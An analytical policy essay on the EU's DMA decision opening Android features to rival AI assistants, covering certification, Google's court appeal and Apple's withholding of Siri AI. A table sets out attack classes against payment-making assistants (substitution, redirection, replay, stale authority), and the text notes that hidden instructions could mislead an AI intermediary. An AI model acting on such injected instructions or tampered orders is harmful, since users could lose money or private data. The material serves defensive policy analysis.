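| Understanding the situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing |
| Taking action | None | App functions; screen automation; system settings |
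| Using the phone's resources | Built-in AI models; the provider's own models; running in the background | None |

The final decision contains 11 features, but *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, counts 12. The April draft listed 13, and the commentary treats one of these, integration with Google's own services, as kept under the new name "access to resources". In the Commission's summary, that name is the heading for a group of features. Access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps now appears under app functions, so the Commission seems to have merged the two features.

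All three ways of taking action are on the restricted list, so an assistant may need certification before it can pay a plumber through the banking app. Live data from the screen and microphone is not on the list, so an assistant that is not allowed to make the payment might still read the invoice and the account balance from the screen if the user consents.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also begin accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. Google must release the features with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year, until Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

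### Who certifies, and by what standard

The Commission states that Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. But a Wolters Kluwer commentary notes that Google approves those third parties, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The measures don't specify how strong this evidence must be. The commentary raises concerns about this power because Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has sometimes flagged harmless ones.

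The standards are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities. A regulator can't check these conditions as easily as it can check whether an app has a particular permission. Google could make them much clearer by adding tests with a definite result, such as changing the amount after approval or disconnecting the assistant while an order is in a queue. The draft terms due in February would be a good place for these tests.

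Giving Google this role is a change of course for the Commission. In March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open iPhones to other companies' watches and headphones, it held that a gatekeeper could not use its discretion to decide who benefits. It also rejected trust as a criterion, because nobody outside the company can verify it. *Keeping the Gate* considers it more likely that the Commission sees assistants as riskier than connected devices than that it has stopped worrying about gatekeepers' discretion. That would be a sound reason, because an assistant, unlike headphones, could empty a user's bank account.

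### What a certificate can and cannot prevent

Certification can reduce all five threats to some extent, because it can require an assistant to include the defences against them. But certification can't check the individual orders the assistant later sends.

| Threat | What certification could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised application | A known developer, isolated add-ons and protected credentials | Flaws that appear or come to light after the assessment |
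| Substitution | Approval tied to the exact order, and a fresh look at the screen before each tap | Changes made by other software on the way to the bank |
| Redirection | Fixed server addresses and a warning about new payees | A forged invoice that the user accepts |
| Replay | The same idempotency key on every retry | Duplicates at a bank that doesn't recognise repeats |
| Stale or revoked authority | Permissions that end with the task | Tokens that still work at the bank after Google suspends the assistant |

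Certification is most useful for keeping out developers who have ignored basic precautions and criminals who pose as assistant makers. It protects much less against an assistant being compromised later. Meta would probably have met any reasonable condition about a developer's reputation and resources, yet researchers found serious flaws in Muse within weeks of its launch. A certificate also covers only the version that the assessors examined, and a company can replace a model in its cloud without changing the app on the phone.

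Suspension partly makes up for this, because Google could cut a compromised assistant off from the restricted features on many phones at once. But it works only after someone has noticed the problem, and it doesn't stop the assistant's cloud service from using accounts it can access directly.

### Google's objection and its appeal

Google is concerned that an assistant with deep access combines powers that phones normally keep apart. MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026) summarises an August blog post in which Google warned of fraud, malware and privacy breaches. Google wanted access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls to remain subject to vetting, certification and enforcement by itself and the phone manufacturers.

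The July decision already allows most of this for device controls, so the remaining disagreement there is mainly about how much say independent certifiers should have. Google's case is stronger for microphones, cameras and screens, because the feature that supplies live data from them is outside the certification scheme. For that feature, the Commission relies on user consent, EU privacy and security law, and Google's general right to take integrity measures. Consent is a weak safeguard on its own if people approve prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did. People may think more about a single decision to let an assistant use the microphone than about the fiftieth prompt in a coding session, but nobody has shown that they do.

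On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, in a case that Digital Policy Alert lists as T-639/26. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* quotes Google's Oliver Bethell as saying that the EU's decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Google also says that Android is already open and interoperable, according to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). This is true of much of Android, but the Commission's finding concerns the particular features that Gemini uses.

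The appeal doesn't suspend Google's obligations unless the court grants interim relief. In early November the law firm Macfarlanes noted in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google had requested such relief only for a separate order to share search data. The court had not ruled on that request, and EU courts have so far declined to suspend any DMA requirement. Developers should therefore plan for the 2027 dates but allow for the court changing the rules later.

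### Why European iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple instead withheld its own assistant. In June 2026, it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Siri AI, the new version of Siri, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple claimed that as soon as Siri AI launched, regulators would require it to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and act across apps without essential protections.

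Apple (2026) had set out the technical argument a month earlier, in its response to the April draft for Android. It argued that only the operating system can enforce limits across all apps. It said that encryption can't protect data from a program that is allowed to read it, and that people can't meaningfully manage lasting permissions for several assistants through consent screens. Apple also complained that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a company known to behave badly. These are good arguments, and the final decision addressed some of them by adding certification and suspension.

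Apple's alternative is the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between outside assistants and the phone. Apple has published little about it, but its May response describes what appears to be the same idea. An outside assistant would send a request to an agent built into the operating system, which would carry it out only as far as system protections and the user's instructions allowed. For example, ChatGPT could propose paying a plumber but could not open or operate the banking app itself. Apple argues that companies could then compete on the quality of their assistants without needing privileged access.

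The proposal's main strength is that it keeps outside assistants away from the apps themselves. But Apple describes the intermediary as "AI-native", so hidden instructions might mislead it too, and the bank would still need to run its own check on payments.

Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had simply asked for an exemption. He also argued, as quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during those 18 months. The European Commission's *EU Citizens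 Q&A* says that the DMA does not prohibit Apple from launching Siri AI. Apple would have to give others equivalent access, with the user's consent, and could take justified measures to protect the system.

Both accounts describe a period in which Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked, but one calls it a gradual rollout and the other an exemption. It is harder to judge whether the Trusted System Agent would eventually have given rivals equal access. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that Apple's proposed intermediary did not go far enough for the regulators, but does not specify what was missing. AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"* records that the Commission refused a public request for its correspondence with Apple on the subject.

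Critics doubt that security is Apple's main motive. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is launching Siri AI in the EU on the Mac, where outside assistants already have much freer access. The difference arises because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA, but not macOS. The Mac launch also shows that Apple tolerates such risks where the law gives it no new duty, although Apple could fairly reply that the Muse flaws on Macs are a reason to keep phones stricter. Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE* reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman believes Apple is using the absence of Siri AI to turn frustrated customers against the regulation. Withholding it is also a risk for Apple, which made nearly 27% of its sales in Europe in its last financial year, according to Euronext's *EU says it held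 constructive talks*. This evidence doesn't settle what Apple's motive is, and its security argument could be correct even if the motive is commercial.

The dispute had not ended by early November 2026. Apple had softened its wording in October, saying it was working constructively with the EU (mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). On 4 November, *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reported that Apple had begun letting all developers connect their apps to Siri AI, but that European iPhones still didn't have it and Apple hadn't said when they would. Gurman's best case was late March 2027. Opening apps to Siri AI doesn't help rival assistants, and may make Apple's own more useful before they get comparable access.

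### Would authority for single actions settle it?

Limiting authority to single actions, as in Das's design, could let an outside assistant be as useful as the platform's own without having broad power over the phone, which much of the argument assumes is impossible. Any assistant could propose a payment, but none could make one that the user hadn't confirmed. A mistake in choosing which assistants to admit would then do less damage, so Google and Apple would have less reason to exclude outside assistants.

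This would help most with the three action features, and much less with those that let an assistant read the screen, listen or search the data that apps store. A system could release one invoice for one payment, but an assistant has to see much of what the user does to make useful suggestions. An assistant that has sent a private conversation to its maker's servers has already caused harm, even if it never gets authority to do anything else.

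The company that runs the enforcement point may compete with the assistants it checks. A bank has no stake in which assistant the user prefers, but for actions on the phone itself, Google or Apple would be checking competitors' requests. Either company could refuse those requests more often or delay them longer, and cite security as the reason. Platforms should therefore have to publish refusal rates and delays for every assistant, including their own. The Android decision makes less information public than the draft would have. Google has to supply a public version of its final report on each feature, but public versions of its other reports only if the Commission asks for them.

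The checking component would also receive information about what people ask rival assistants to do. An intermediary that interprets whole requests, as Apple's might, would receive more of this information than one that checks only the payee, the amount and the user's confirmation. The check should run on the phone and send no copy of the request to the platform's maker. The outside assistant should receive only the data it needs for the task.

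Equal treatment may be the hardest condition for the platforms to accept. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* explains that the April draft measured rivals' access against what Google gives its own services. The final decision keeps that principle, requiring solutions as effective as Google's own and prohibiting extra friction for users. Google would struggle to justify requiring a new confirmation for each ChatGPT payment if Gemini could use a standing permission. The rule would be much easier to defend as a security measure if it applied to both. The Commission's summary describes certification only for third-party apps, so Google could strengthen its case by putting Gemini through the same tests and publishing the results.
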